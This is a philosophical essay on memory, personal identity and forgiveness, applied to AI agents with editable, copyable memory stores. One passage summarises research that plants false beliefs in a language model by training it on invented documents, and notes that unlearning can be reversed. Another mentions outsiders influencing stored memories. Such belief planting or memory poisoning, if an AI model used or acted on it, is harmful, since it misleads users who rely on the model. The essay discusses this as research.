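If a woman can remember her grandparents' wartime experiences, as the latest simulation theory allows, then remembering an experience can't be what makes her the person who had it. Vanbeveren-Lee adds a bodily condition, which would rule out her being one of her grandparents. But identity then depends a good deal on the body, whereas Locke based it on consciousness.

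What counts as perfect recall also depends on the theory of memory. For a causal theorist, it means that no memory trace is ever lost. A simulationist could only take it to mean that a person always constructs the past correctly, which might be possible even after losing most of their traces.

### Connectedness, continuity and a calculation

Derek Parfit revised Locke's theory in *Reasons and Persons* (1984) to allow for forgetting. He uses "connectedness" to mean the direct psychological links between a person at one time and at another. These links include memories, the connection between an intention and the later act that carries it out, and beliefs, desires and character traits that persist. Connectedness comes in degrees. Continuity consists of overlapping chains of strong connectedness, so a person in old age can be continuous with their childhood self without any direct link between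 the two. The general and the boy are an example, at least as far as memory goes.

Suppose, purely for illustration, that a woman loses a tenth of her remaining links to herself at 30 every year. The share that survives after *n* years is

share = 0.9^n

This is 53 per cent after six years and 48 per cent after seven. Suppose also that connectedness counts as strong when at least half the links survive. Then at 36 she is strongly connected to herself at 30, and at 42 to herself at 36. But at 42 she has only 28 per cent of the links to herself at 30, so the strong connection doesn't carry over. This is the brave officer's problem in numbers. Continuity does carry over, because the chain through 36 is enough. (A constant rate is a simplification. Forgetting usually slows down, so real links would probably thin out less in later years than these figures suggest.)

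Under perfect recall, she keeps all her memory links. At 80 she can recall her thirtieth birthday as well as she could at 31. But memory is only one kind of link, and the others may still weaken. If half her links at 30 were memories, and she keeps all of those while the rest decline by a tenth a year, the totals are as follows.

| Years after 30 | Links left if all kinds decline (%) | Links left if memories never decline (%) |
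|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90 | 95 |
| 7 | 48 | 74 |
| 20 | 12 | 56 |
| 50 | 0.5 | 50 |

In the right-hand column, the total never falls below half, however much she changes. By the age of 80 she might have given up nearly every value and ambition she had at 30, and her memories alone would still make her count as strongly connected to her 30-year-old self. That should make us suspicious of simply counting links. Strohminger and Nichols's survey of patients' relatives suggests that the links perfect recall preserves matter much less to other people than moral character does.

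The same thing could happen to an AI assistant much faster. A company might keep every record of its conversations with a user but replace the model that reads them with one that has different habits and priorities. The next morning, all the records would still be there, but the user might feel that she was talking to a stranger who had read her letters. On the causal theory, reading out a transcript isn't remembering, so even a complete archive might provide no memory links.

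### Stronger, or only different

Identity is a matter of yes or no, so perfect recall doesn't make anyone more identical with their earlier self. If continuity is enough for identity, the forgetful woman of 80 is the same person she was at 30, and so is a woman who remembers every day in between. Connectedness, by contrast, comes in degrees. Parfit thought it was a large part of what matters in survival, and anyone who agrees has a reason to say that perfect recall gives a person more of what matters.

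Even with more links, a person's early years can take up a smaller share of her mind as she ages. If a woman with perfect recall forms the same number of memories every year, those from before 30 make up all her memories at 30 but only 37.5 per cent at 80, though she has forgotten none of them.

Over long periods, ordinary people depend heavily on the chain to persist, because they have lost most of their direct links to childhood. Someone with perfect recall would have direct links to every year of their life and would hardly need the chain. This gives some support to the conclusion that an AI system with a growing, lossless memory persists in a less humanlike way, provided that its records count as memories. But this difference is not a defect by Locke's standards, and he would have compared such a being to Pascal or the angels. The difference also does not support the premise that forgetting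 helps to constitute human identity, because forgetting only removes links in both Locke's theory and Parfit's, and Parfit's theory allows for that loss without requiring it.

### Answering for the distant past

Locke writes that if he were still conscious of something he did a thousand years ago, he would be as justly accountable for it "as I am for what I did the last moment". This means that a person with perfect recall would remain fully accountable for every conscious act, however long ago it happened.

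Parfit imagines a man of 90, a deserving winner of the Nobel Peace Prize, who confesses that at 20 he injured a policeman in a drunken brawl. Parfit suggests that the man may no longer deserve punishment, because his connections to his younger self are now so weak. If he lost a tenth of them each year, 0.06 per cent would remain after 70 years. Yet the old man must remember the brawl, or at least know about it, to confess. He has mainly lost the young man's character and aims, and he could lose those just as thoroughly with a perfect memory.

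Locke's reasoning doesn't rule this out. He asks what difference there would be between punishing a man for something he could never be made conscious of and creating him miserable. This is a powerful reason to excuse people who have completely forgotten what they did, but no reason to think that those who remember stay equally guilty for ever. Remembering an act lets a person explain it, apologise for it or make amends, but it doesn't determine how much blame he still deserves.

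Forgetting fits machines badly, even as an excuse. Locke's courts punish the drunkard because they can't look into his memory, but investigators can often check an agent's stored memory for a record of an action. It would be strange if the agent's responsibility depended on what they found, as it would on Locke's view, because anyone could then clear the agent of blame by deleting its log. Butler insisted that an action belongs to the being who did it, whether or not that being remembers it.

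## Memory that other people can edit and copy

A developer can delete an entry from an agent's memory with a single command. The way the company that built the memory store designed it determines whether the information is actually erased and whether anyone can find out who deleted it.

### What people can do to a store

Anthropic's managed agents keep their memories as text documents. According to Anthropic's *Using agent memory*, a developer can read, rewrite, rename or delete any of them, and can add memories before an agent first runs. An agent could therefore start its first session with notes about events it never experienced.

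Every change adds a version to the store's history. Anthropic's *Memory Versions* explains that each version records who made the change, which may be a human user, an outside program or an agent in a particular session. To undo a change, a developer copies the old text back, which adds another version. Deleting a memory doesn't delete its history, so a developer who removes the record of a broken promise leaves evidence of doing so. Anthropic keeps the versions of a deleted memory for 30 days, but may then discard them. A developer can also redact an old version, which removes the text but keeps the record of who changed it and when. Deleting the whole store deletes its history too.

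OpenAI's *Memory in ChatGPT* distinguishes several kinds of removal available to ordinary users. "Don't mention this again" makes ChatGPT refer to something less often but leaves the source in place, so it is a form of disregard. Deletion is closer to erasure, but the same fact may be in several places. ChatGPT stores a saved memory separately from the chat it came from, so deleting one can leave the other in place. If our user wanted to remove every sign that she was once vegetarian, she would have to check the memory summary, her saved memories, her current and archived chats, her files and any connected apps. She couldn't use the summary to confirm that nothing was left, because it omits some of what ChatGPT can draw on. OpenAI may also keep logs of deleted saved memories for up to 30 days.

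People often edit what an AI system remembers about them. In *Eternal Sunshine of the Spotless Chat* (2026), Loomba and Leong, who work at a law firm, note that European and Californian law give people a right to have stored information about them corrected. In California, this includes inferences the system has made about them. Nobody has a comparable right over a friend's memory. Other people may also control what the system remembers. According to OpenAI's *Memory FAQ (Business Version)*, for example, a business workspace owner who turns memory off also deletes the members' saved memories. Outsiders are also a risk, because anyone who can influence what is stored may be able to influence what the system does later.

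Users can also move memories between rival products. In March 2026 Google introduced a tool for importing them into Gemini. Sanglaji (2026) presented it in *Make the switch* as a way to avoid starting over with an assistant that doesn't know you. According to Google's *Import from other AI platforms to Gemini Apps*, the user copies a prompt into the old assistant, which writes out what it remembers about her, and she pastes the answer into Gemini. She can also upload her full chat history. The instructions include no check on whether the pasted text is accurate or even about her, so she could leave out things that embarrass her or paste in her sister's memories.

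This copying is less exact than duplicating a file, because the old assistant compiles the list and the new one selects what to keep. Anthropic's *Import and export your memory from Claude* warns that importing is experimental and that Claude may not retain personal details unrelated to work. Gaertner (2026), in *A Durable Synthesis of You*, adds that such a log contains less of what the user said than of a system's interpretation of what she meant.

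### Changing the weights

Weights are much harder to edit than notes. One method is to train the model further on documents that treat a falsehood as true. Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) did this to Llama 3.3 70B in *Believe It or Not*, using 40,000 invented documents for each false claim, mixed with as many ordinary web pages. One claim was that cakes should bake at 450°F instead of 350°F. The model applied these claims in related tasks, such as writing code for a smart oven. It usually kept to them even when the researchers told it that it had just been trained on something false, or when another model argued with it. Claims that contradicted basic knowledge, such as that gravity follows an inverse cube law, were more fragile.

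More targeted methods change selected weights to replace one fact with another. In the same study, a leading method of this kind often changed one aspect of a claim without making the model apply the change consistently. Repeated edits can also damage a model. *Sequential knowledge editing breaks a model's ability to tell good evidence* (2026) reports that after 1,000 edits, three of five combinations of model and method had fallen to about the level of guessing on a general knowledge test, although they still scored perfectly on the usual measure of whether the edits had worked. That measure may overstate how well edits work. In a more realistic test of up to 1,000 successive edits, *The Mirage of Model Editing* (2025) found that one method made models give the new answer 40.5 per cent of the time, while the others averaged 9.3 per cent.

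Unlearning is an attempt to make a model behave as though it had never seen certain data. *Unlearning Isn't Deletion* (Xu, Yue and colleagues, 2025) tested several methods on a model that scored 78.9 per cent on the data it was supposed to forget. One method lowered this to between 66 and 71 per cent, depending on the settings. After brief retraining on the same data, the score returned to about 77 per cent.

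This result alone can't show that the information had survived, because the model might have learned it again. A better test, suggested by Ebbinghaus's savings method, is whether the model relearns the material faster than a model that never saw it. Xu and colleagues also cite studies in which training on unrelated data revived the supposedly forgotten knowledge. That is stronger evidence, since unrelated data can't teach a model the missing facts. At least some unlearning therefore makes information inaccessible without erasing it. Xu and colleagues found one case of targeted forgetting that seemed irreversible, but they describe such forgetting as exceptionally hard to achieve.

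### Changing what a person remembers

Other people can alter human memories too. In "The Formation of False Memories" (1995), the psychologists Elizabeth Loftus and Jacqueline Pickrell gave 24 adults short accounts of four events from their childhoods. Relatives had supplied three of the events, and the researchers had invented the fourth, about getting lost in a shopping mall. In later interviews, six of the 24 said they remembered the invented event fully or in part.

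Estimates of how often this works depend on what counts as a memory. In 2017 Alan Scoboria and colleagues applied one set of criteria to 423 reports from eight such experiments. They classified 30 per cent as false memories and found that another 23 per cent of participants had accepted the event to some degree without remembering it. In a review that year, Chris Brewin and Bernice Andrews estimated that about 47 per cent of participants have some experience of recollecting the event, but only 15 per cent develop what researchers would call a full memory. Critics point out that many children do get lost, so some participants may have been recalling something real. Researchers also disagree about whether the results apply to traumatic events, which experimenters can't ethically try to implant in the same way. Even if the lower estimates are right, other people can add events to someone's remembered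 past. People with HSAM are also prone to false memories.

Ordinary testimony often changes people's memories, usually for the better. A man who learns from his mother that a childhood holiday was in Wales, not Cornwall, may picture Wales from then on. In *AI and memory*, Hoskins (2024) argues that AI increasingly supplies the context in which people reconstruct the past, but does not measure how much chatbots change memories. If the argument is right, someone who edits an assistant's notes might indirectly edit its user's memory too.

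Editing a machine's memory store is far more precise than trying to change a person's memory. Loftus and Pickrell needed help from relatives, and most of their participants still didn't remember the false event. A developer can replace "vegetarian" with "eats fish" without changing any other word. The effect on the agent is less predictable, because it may not read the note or may follow an older one.

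An agent's memory store is also easier to return to an earlier state than human memory. Experimenters can tell participants that an event was invented, but they have no copy of what the participants remembered beforehand, and human memory has no log of changes. An agent's store may have a complete log, but the agent normally reads only the current files, while developers consult the history through a separate interface. So the people who can change an agent's memory may know more about its reliability than the agent does.

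People may be better than language models at noticing that something is wrong. When Loftus and Pickrell revealed that one of the four events was false, 19 of the 24 participants correctly identified it. *Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models* (Wang, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) reports that Claude Opus 4.5 recognized 9 to 35 per cent of the passages that researchers had inserted among its own outputs to contradict its preferences, and never disowned a passage it had written. The two results aren't directly comparable, since Loftus and Pickrell's participants knew that exactly one event was false. An altered note in a file may be even harder to detect, because the words "eats fish" don't indicate who typed them.

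Persuading someone that a memory is wrong also differs from overwriting it. A man whose mother tells him about Wales can ask how she knows, and if he remembers the Cornish coast clearly enough, he can decide that she is mistaken. Our user can give her assistant a similar chance by telling it in conversation that its note is out of date. If she edits the note directly, the assistant has nothing to weigh against the new version. Humans have no real equivalent of direct editing, except perhaps brain injury, which is never so exact.

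### One past and two agents

Copying raises a problem that philosophers had discussed mostly in thought experiments. In *Reasons and Persons*, Parfit imagines that he is one of identical triplets. An accident fatally injures his body and his brothers' brains, and surgeons transplant half of his brain into each brother's body. Both people who wake up seem to remember his life and have his character. This is fission, the division of one person into two.

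Parfit might be one of the two people, but there is no reason to think he is one rather than the other. He can't be both, because identity is transitive and the two would then be the same man, yet they can live in different cities and never meet. It also seems odd to say that he is neither. If only one transplant had succeeded, most people would say that he had survived, and it is hard to see how a second success could kill him. Parfit accepts that he would be neither, but argues that identity is not what matters. He thinks the outcome is about as good as ordinary survival, because he would have the same connectedness and continuity with each of them as with a single survivor.

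Suppose a developer copies the travel assistant's store on Monday and starts a second agent from the copy, with the same model. *Persistent Identity in AI Agents* (2026) notes that forking an agent is an analogue of fission, and Parfit's argument applies with little change. The original file is older, but it would be strange if that determined which agent was the original assistant. The developer could delete that file and start both agents from copies without changing what either could do. A name doesn't help either. Zhao and Zhao (2026) point out in *Runtime-Independent Persistent Agents* that if someone copies an agent's files to two servers, both copies contain the same identifier.

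The agents will then diverge. If the store had 1,000 notes, each agent adds 100 a week and nobody deletes any, the original notes will make up half of each agent's notes after ten weeks and about 16 per cent after a year. Parfit's two survivors would gradually forget their common past, but these agents could both keep theirs indefinitely, even as they come to have little else in common.

*How to Count AIs* (2026) finds psychological features more promising than physical continuity for telling AI agents apart. This is sensible when agents have different histories and aims, but on the first day the two copies have the same histories and aims. To count them as two, we need something else, such as the fact that each is running separately.

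The number of copies matters in practice. Suppose the assistant had promised a hotel that it would confirm a booking by Friday, and both copies have a record of the promise. The hotel may receive two bookings if both act on it, or none if each leaves it to the other. Zhao and Zhao's solution is to let only one copy continue with authority. Before an agent moves, the old one stops accepting work, and the system advances a counter so that participating services reject anything the old agent sends. The new agent starts only after checks on its identity, memory and software. This procedure determines which agent should confirm the booking, but it leaves open who made the promise. Zhao and Zhao explicitly use "identity" in a functional sense and make no claim about personhood.

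Several agents can also share a store without copying it. Anthropic's *Built-in memory for Claude Managed Agents* gives the example of a read-only store for a whole organization, alongside separate stores for individual users. If the agents can write to a shared store, one can learn from a mistake another made earlier the same day. This arrangement resembles a ship's log more than Parfit's fission. Several officers record what happened on their own watches and read about the others', without confusing what they read about with what they witnessed.

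### Two pasts and one agent

A developer can also give one agent two histories. Anthropic allows up to eight memory stores per session, so an agent could have a travel assistant's notes in one folder and a research assistant's in another. If someone then merged the folders and removed the labels, it might be impossible to tell which assistant each note came from. A ChatGPT user can already merge her personal memories into a business workspace, and OpenAI says this can't be undone. Both sets of memories come from the same user's chats, though, and OpenAI doesn't let users transfer memories to one another.

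Parfit considered fusion, in which two people become one. Some of their traits could exist side by side, while incompatible ones might weaken or cancel out. He jokes that if a socialist who loves Wagner fused with a conservative who hates Wagner, the result would be a "tone-deaf floating voter". An agent with two sets of notes can instead keep both "the user likes long reports" and "the user likes short reports", and follow whichever it happens to retrieve.

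When the memories of several agents are merged, two records can seem to conflict even though both are true. If a woman remembers being in Lisbon and in Oslo at noon on the same day, at least one memory must be wrong. But if an agent has notes from two conversations that took place at the same time, both may be accurate, because different agents wrote them.

Because a stored memory can be copied, it doesn't show whose past it records. A person who accurately remembers making a promise can normally infer that she made it, because nobody can copy another person's memory traces into her brain. Implanted memories don't undermine this inference much, since they are usually of things that never happened. An agent's note, however, can be correct in every detail and describe what a different agent did. Suppose a developer starts 20 new agents from a store in which an earlier agent wrote "I promised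 not to contact the client before Friday." All 20 can read the sentence, but none of them was running when the earlier agent made the promise. Having the note doesn't settle whether any of them is the agent that promised, because that depends on a theory of identity.

*Agency as a New Organizing Abstraction for Computer Science* recommends that an agent treat its own observations differently from claims by agents it has no reason to trust. That is good advice if the agent can tell the two apart. Anthropic's version history records which session wrote a note, but if someone copies only the text into another product, the copy won't include that record.

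### Agents and present products

There is a good case that these features make current AI products persist in a less humanlike way. Human beings don't divide or merge, and nobody can restore a person's childhood memories to the way they were last month. The opposing view is that these features result from how companies build products, and an AI agent need not have them.

Editing is easier to prevent than copying. A company could make old notes read-only, encrypt the store, or use digital signatures so that an agent would notice any unauthorized change. Whoever holds the keys could still make changes. If nobody held them, the company couldn't correct a harmful mistake or change what the store says about a user when she asks. So companies will probably keep editing possible, even though agents don't require it.

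Encryption does less to prevent copying, because an encrypted file is as easy to duplicate as any other. A company could tie the key to one piece of hardware, making copies useless elsewhere, but the agent would lose its memory if that hardware failed. Zhao and Zhao's method allows backups but relies on people and software to cooperate. They say it can't control a detached copy that has its own working credentials. An agent can therefore continue as a single individual only if someone keeps enforcing this, whereas humans need no enforcement because nobody knows how to copy a brain.

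That too may be only a fact about present technology. If surgeons learned to do what Parfit imagined, people who never had the operation would go on living just as they do now. Similarly, an agent whose store nobody has ever altered or copied has a single, unbroken history, even though someone could have interfered with it. The possibility gives it a reason to doubt its memories, but doesn't change what happened to it. I therefore find the second view more persuasive. An agent's persistence becomes less humanlike when people actually divide, merge or rewrite it, not merely because they could.

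The fact that other people can edit and copy an agent's memory does little to support the idea that the agent becomes less humanlike as its memory grows. A developer can copy a store of ten notes as exactly as one of 10,000, which is Anthropic's limit. A larger store may make an agent's behaviour depend more on its notes and less on the model it shares with other agents, so an editor could change more of what makes the agent distinctive. But a single false note about whom to trust could do more harm than losing 1,000 notes about restaurants.

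## Forgiveness and grudges in agents that never forget

Even a true note about whom to trust can do harm if an agent never stops acting on it. The agent could still distrust someone ten years after a single instance of bad behavior, because its record is unchanged. People usually get over such things, and they talk of forgiving and forgetting as if the two went together. If forgiving requires forgetting, an agent with a complete record can never forgive anyone.

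### Forgiving what one remembers

*Forgetting to Un-Forgive* (Jones and Tierney, 2023) describes two doctoral students, Emma and Olivia. Olivia tells Emma that she writes like an undergraduate and should consider dropping out. Emma is hurt and stops exchanging drafts with her. A week later Olivia apologizes, explains that she has been feeling insecure about her own writing, and promises to be kinder, and Emma forgives her.

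On the usual philosophical account, Emma forgives Olivia by giving up her resentment while still believing that Olivia wronged her. Jones and Tierney cite Pamela Hieronymi, who holds that a forgiver must keep three judgements: that the act was wrong, that the offender is someone we can hold responsible, and that the victim ought not to be wronged. If Emma decides that the comments were fair, she has nothing to forgive. If she learns that someone had drugged Olivia, she excuses her. If she tells herself that nobody could expect better of Olivia, she has lowered her opinion of Olivia without forgiving her.

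Forgetting the comments would remove all three judgements. But L'Hote, in *Memory and the Scope of Personal Forgiveness*, points out that if forgetting were enough for forgiveness, a total amnesiac would forgive everything. A victim would forgive a blow to the head that was hard enough to cause amnesia, but not a lighter one that they remembered. L'Hote therefore argues that a forgiver must have the wrong explicitly in mind. This need not be an episodic memory. A woman who was absent when a friend gave away her secret can forgive him if she knows that he did it. So an agent that only reads about a wrong in its records might know enough to forgive it. However, L'Hote also requires the knowledge to be conscious, which is hard to establish for an agent.

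It is less clear how much a forgiver has to know. L'Hote imagines Martin, whose father abused him as a child. Martin remembers the shouting and shoving, has forgotten that his father locked him in a closet, and wrongly believes that his father killed his pet frog. If forgiving required complete accuracy, Martin could forgive very little, but if it required only knowing that someone had wronged him somehow, he could forgive things that would enrage him if he found out about them. Unlike Martin, an agent with a complete record could know exactly what it was forgiving.

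Jones and Tierney argue that if Emma later forgot the comments, she would no longer forgive Olivia, and that she might have good reason to forget them on purpose if the memory was ruining her work. Emma would indeed no longer have any attitude to the comments, but Olivia would still be someone whom Emma had forgiven, just as a debtor doesn't owe the money again when the lender forgets cancelling the loan.

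### Blotting out and covering up

In *The Ethics of Memory*, the philosopher Avishai Margalit (2002) finds two competing pictures of forgiveness in the Bible. One is blotting out, as when God promises in Jeremiah to forgive people's wrongdoing and remember their sin no more. The other is covering up, which means disregarding a wrong without forgetting it. Margalit compares the first to deleting a sentence from a manuscript and the second to crossing it out but leaving it visible under the line.

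Margalit prefers covering up, partly because people can decide to do it. Telling jurors to forget inadmissible evidence only makes them more likely to remember it, but a judge can ask them not to use it as a reason for their verdict. In the same way, Emma can decide that Olivia's comments will no longer be a reason to treat her coldly. Joseph Raz calls this an exclusionary reason, a reason not to act on certain other reasons. In Genesis, by contrast, Rebecca sends Jacob away until his brother Esau forgets that Jacob cheated him. If Esau forgets, he will no longer want to kill Jacob, but he won't have forgiven him.

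Deciding to forgive is only the beginning, because Emma may stay angry for months. Margalit writes that total forgiveness entails forgetting, but he regards this as an ideal that humans perhaps cannot reach. In his considered view, forgiveness succeeds when a person overcomes the resentment and can recall the injury without reliving the emotion. Until then, a forgiver has a second-order desire, which is a desire about her own desires. Emma may still want to hurt Olivia, but her desire not to act on that is stronger.

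Ricoeur reaches a similar view less directly. L'Hote quotes him asking whether forgiveness is "a sort of happy forgetting" and then, more fundamentally, "reconciled memory". Ricoeur rejects amnesia as a way of forgiving, but he says people find the idea of a memory like Funes's monstrous. Even so, a person could be reconciled to a past she remembered in full.

Jeffrey Blustein thinks some of the bad feeling should remain as well. According to a review of his book *Forgiveness and Remembrance* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, he argues that nobody can appreciate the wrongness of a betrayal without feeling bad about it, though the feeling can be sadness or disappointment instead of anger. A victim who felt nothing might also be easier to hurt again. For Blustein, forgiving means bringing these feelings under control so that they no longer disrupt the victim's life or turn her against the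 offender. He recommends that people "forget and forgive", where forgetting means making the memory less intrusive.

L'Hote objects that frequent remembering is not in itself an obstacle to forgiveness. Suppose Isaiah promised to collect Breonna from the airport and left her stranded. She might think about it every week because she is a philosopher who uses it as an example, yet bear him no ill will. Nima Veiseh, who has HSAM, says forgetting is "a luxury I don't have" and that he therefore has to learn to forgive genuinely. Basu also cites Veiseh, but as evidence that forgiving is harder for someone who can't forget. Both could be right, because constant reminders might make resentment harder, but not impossible, to give up.

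### Whether forgiving makes forgetting easier

*Forgiving you is hard, but forgetting seems easy* (Noreen, Bierman and MacLeod, 2014) tested whether forgiving and forgetting go together. Thirty students imagined being the victims of 40 wrongs, such as infidelity, slander and theft, and said which they would forgive. In one, a professor wrongly insists that a student plagiarized, the university expels the student, and the professor later tries to put things right.

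One to two weeks later, each student learned to associate 24 of these wrongs, half of which they had forgiven, with unrelated cue words. In a version of the think/no-think experiment, they then had to recall some of the wrongs and suppress others, with 16 trials for each wrong. A third set had no trials. Finally, they tried to recall all 24.

| Instruction | Forgiven wrongs recalled (%) | Unforgiven wrongs recalled (%) |
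|---|---|---|
| Think about it | 77.5 | 69.2 |
| None | 60.8 | 63.3 |
| Keep it out of mind | 38.3 | 61.7 |

When the students tried not to think about a wrong they had forgiven, their recall of it fell by 22.5 percentage points. For unforgiven wrongs, the difference was less than 2 points and not significant. Without any instruction, they remembered forgiven wrongs about as well as unforgiven ones. Forgiving a wrong did not make them forget it, though it may have made it easier to forget on purpose.

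Even that conclusion is uncertain, because the students chose what to forgive, and they forgave the milder offences. On average, they rated the forgiven wrongs 4.0 out of 7 for seriousness and the unforgiven ones 6.6. A serious wrong may be harder to put out of mind whether or not the victim forgives it. The wrongs were also imaginary, and each student had only four in each of the six groups. Suppressing a wrong did not make the students more forgiving.

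PsyPost's *Scientists shed light on how forgiveness does and doesn’t reshape memories* reports that people remembered real offences they had forgiven just as well as those they hadn't, but found the forgiven ones less painful. This suggests that forgiveness doesn't require forgetting, and supports Margalit's view that it requires letting go of the emotion. People also rated the forgiven offences as slightly less wrong, so what people call forgiveness may partly consist of deciding that the offence wasn't so bad.

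### Whether people are owed some forgetting

Even if people can forgive offenders without forgetting what they did, offenders might still have a claim to be forgotten. Basu argues that the stories other people tell about us help make us who we are, so we have an interest in their letting go of stories that no longer fit. Parents do wrong if they still think of their child as the person they imagined before the child came out, even if they never mention it. American juvenile courts used to destroy young people's records for a similar reason, so that their teenage mistakes would not restrict them as adults.

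Basu also discusses Mario Costeja González, who wanted two newspaper notices about the auction of his home taken down because he had long since settled the debts behind it. In 2014 a European court allowed the notices to stay online but required Google to remove its links to them, making the notices harder to find.

Basu holds that weightier considerations can override the duty to forget. Basu also concedes that there might be no duty to forget something if people could remember it without being affected by it, but adds that they would then be treating it as forgotten. So people are owed protection from the influence of outdated information. It would be enough for the parents to disregard such information, but perhaps not for an employer who comes across an old arrest record.

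Viktor Mayer-Schönberger's book *Delete* (2009) makes the case on a larger scale. "For us humans, forgetting has been the norm and remembering the exception," he writes (quoted in Jotwell, an online law journal). Cheap storage and fast searching have reversed this. According to Parsons's review of *Delete*, Mayer-Schönberger fears that people will censor themselves because they can't know who will read their words decades later. He also thinks digital records make it hard to keep past events in their proper place in time. For example, a woman who searches her old emails for a friend's address might find an insult she had got over and become angry again. The Oxford Internet Institute's *Why we need to let our online memories go* (2012) summarizes his view that forgetting allows people to grow, learn and forgive.

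His solution is to give every file an expiry date, after which the computer deletes it. Parsons shares the aim but objects that users would click past the prompts, that viruses could alter the dates, and that the scheme would have to be adopted worldwide. It is also a weak way to encourage forgiveness, because files expire whether or not anyone has apologized. Records of a remorseful friend and an unrepentant fraudster could disappear on the same day. Like Esau's forgetting, this might bring peace but would not be forgiveness.

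Boyle applies the worry to AI, arguing that forgetting helps people get along and that machines that never forgot would be socially dangerous. Few people would want to live with an assistant that brought up every broken resolution and lost temper, but an assistant could remember these things and tactfully not mention them. Boyle herself observes that forgetting can hurt people by suggesting that something did not matter. A user who had told her assistant about her mother's death would probably be hurt if it forgot.

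Victims have claims too. If Olivia had sent cruel comments to a dozen students, and their department deleted each complaint once she had apologized, the thirteenth student would have no warning. Blustein argues that for groups that have suffered oppression, public remembrance has a value of its own, because it informs later generations and helps them prevent the same thing from happening again. Basu accepts that we also have a duty to know, which sometimes takes precedence, and that some acts should perhaps stay on the record forever. Margalit denies that we have any general duty to forget, since who we are depends on remembering what was important in our lives. He also thinks that victims don't in general owe offenders forgiveness. They may owe it to themselves, he says, but telling that to a mother whose son was murdered by a torturer would sound hollow, if not hideous.

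These are strong objections to a general policy of erasure, but they don't rule out disregarding what is kept. A department can keep a complaint for the victim's sake and for any later investigation without letting it affect whether Olivia gets a desk by the window.

### A grudge that fits in one bit

The prisoner's dilemma, a simple game, helps to separate what an agent remembers from how it treats people. Two players each choose to cooperate or defect. In a common version, each gets R = 3 if both cooperate and P = 1 if both defect. If only one defects, that player gets T = 5 and the other gets S = 0. Suppose the same two players meet repeatedly, and each does the opposite of what they intended, by mistake, 1 per cent of the time.

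A grim-trigger player cooperates until the other player defects, and then defects for ever. It needs only one bit of memory, to record whether the other has ever defected. If two such players each have a 1% chance of defecting by mistake in any round, the probability that at least one of them does so is 1 − 0.99², or 0.0199, so cooperation ends after about 50 rounds on average. A grim-trigger player can forget when the offence happened and how often the other had cooperated before it, and still never forgive the other player.

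Generous tit-for-tat also needs only one bit, for the other player's last move. It cooperates if the other cooperated. If the other defected, it cooperates anyway with probability

g = min(1 − (T − R)/(R − S), (R − P)/(T − P))

The first term ensures that a single defection doesn't benefit the defector. The defector gains T − R at once, but loses R − S in the next round if the generous player retaliates, which happens with probability 1 − g. The expected loss, (1 − g)(R − S), must therefore be at least T − R. The second term does the same for constant defection, whose average payoff per round, gT + (1 − g)P, must not exceed R. With these payoffs the two terms are 1/3 and 1/2, so a generous player forgives one defection in three.

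When two generous players meet, a mistake leads to two retaliations on average before they cooperate again. They both cooperate in about 94 per cent of rounds, however long the game lasts. In a game of 1,000 rounds, two grim-trigger players both cooperate in about 5 per cent of rounds.

A complete record of the game would not change how these players play, because neither strategy uses one, but it could help a player with a strategy that did. A generous player who meets a constant defector goes on forgiving a third of its defections, and gets about 0.67 points a round while the defector gets 2.33. A player with a record could tell that these defections were not mistakes. If mistakes happen 1 per cent of the time, the chance of five or more in ten moves is about one in 40 million. So memory can make it safer to be lenient, because the player can tell when to stop forgiving.

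In these strategies the memory is separate from the rule for using it, which may not be true of a language model. Once a note about an old offence is in the context window, it may influence the model's answers even if the model has been told to disregard it. Margalit's judge has the same difficulty, since jurors can leave evidence out of their reasons and still be swayed by it. As with other records, the remedy is to keep such notes out of the window until they are needed, which doesn't require deleting them.

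### Whether a lenient agent forgives

Suppose Olivia tells an AI research agent that she has checked some data when she hasn't, wasting a week of its work. She admits this, apologizes and corrects the data. The agent keeps a full record of the episode but works with her as it did before. Whether it has forgiven her depends on what forgiveness is.

Jones and Tierney distinguish two models of forgiveness. In the first, forgiving restores the offender's standing or releases her from obligations, which an agent can do. Banks forgive debts in much the same sense without having resented anyone, and cancelling a debt is one of the biblical pictures of forgiveness that Margalit describes. In the second, forgiving means giving up resentment or a similar emotion, so an agent that never felt any has nothing to give up. However, L'Hote mentions that Glen Pettigrove denies that a forgiver must first feel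 anger. The reviewer in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews suggests that forgiveness may consist mainly in a commitment to resist hostile thoughts and behaviour, and an agent might be able to make that commitment.

Hieronymi's third judgement, that the victim ought not to be wronged, is harder to apply. Wasting an agent's time may not wrong the agent, just as entering the wrong figures doesn't wrong a calculator. If Olivia wronged anyone, it may have been the person the agent was working for. Philosophers disagree about whether only victims can forgive, so it is doubtful whether the agent could forgive her on that person's behalf.

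An agent that used generous tit-for-tat would only be acting as if it forgave, because chance would decide which offences it overlooked. It would treat Olivia's lie the same as an honest slip, although a slip should be excused rather than forgiven. An agent would come much closer to forgiving if it still judged the lie to be wrong but restored Olivia's standing because she had put it right. It would have the policy that Margalit describes, though perhaps not the struggle with resentment. Deleting the record would not bring it any closer, since it would then have no offence to forgive.

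### Apology, amends and renewed trust

Repairing a relationship after a wrong usually takes more than a change of attitude in one person. Jones and Tierney list several reasons an offender's remorse might count in favour of forgiving her. It may show that she is no longer a threat, that she and the victim now agree about what was wrong, or that she has had a change of heart. Margalit adds that although remorse can't undo the past, it creates a rift between the act and the person who did it.

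To respond to remorse, the research agent would have to distinguish a sincere apology from a convenient one. A record would help, because a third apology for the same kind of lie is weaker evidence of remorse than the first. In a later version of Jones and Tierney's story, Emma overhears Olivia planning to undermine her confidence again, which gives her good reason to withdraw her forgiveness. If Emma had forgotten the first incident, she would be slower to see what Olivia was doing.

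Forgiving someone doesn't require trusting them as much as before. L'Hote gives the example of a woman who forgives a friend for betraying a confidence but is less likely to confide in him in future. The agent could likewise work with Olivia again but check her data, checking less as she proved reliable. If it kept checking forever, whatever she did, it would be acting like a milder version of the grim-trigger player.

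Memory is even more important when the agent is the offender. Suppose it deletes a chapter of Olivia's thesis and apologizes. Language models apologize readily, so the apology is weak evidence of remorse. It would give better evidence by recovering the chapter, telling her exactly what went wrong and taking more care with her files from then on. If its next session begins with no record of the incident, it won't know that it owes her anything, and she will have to explain what happened again before it can even apologize.
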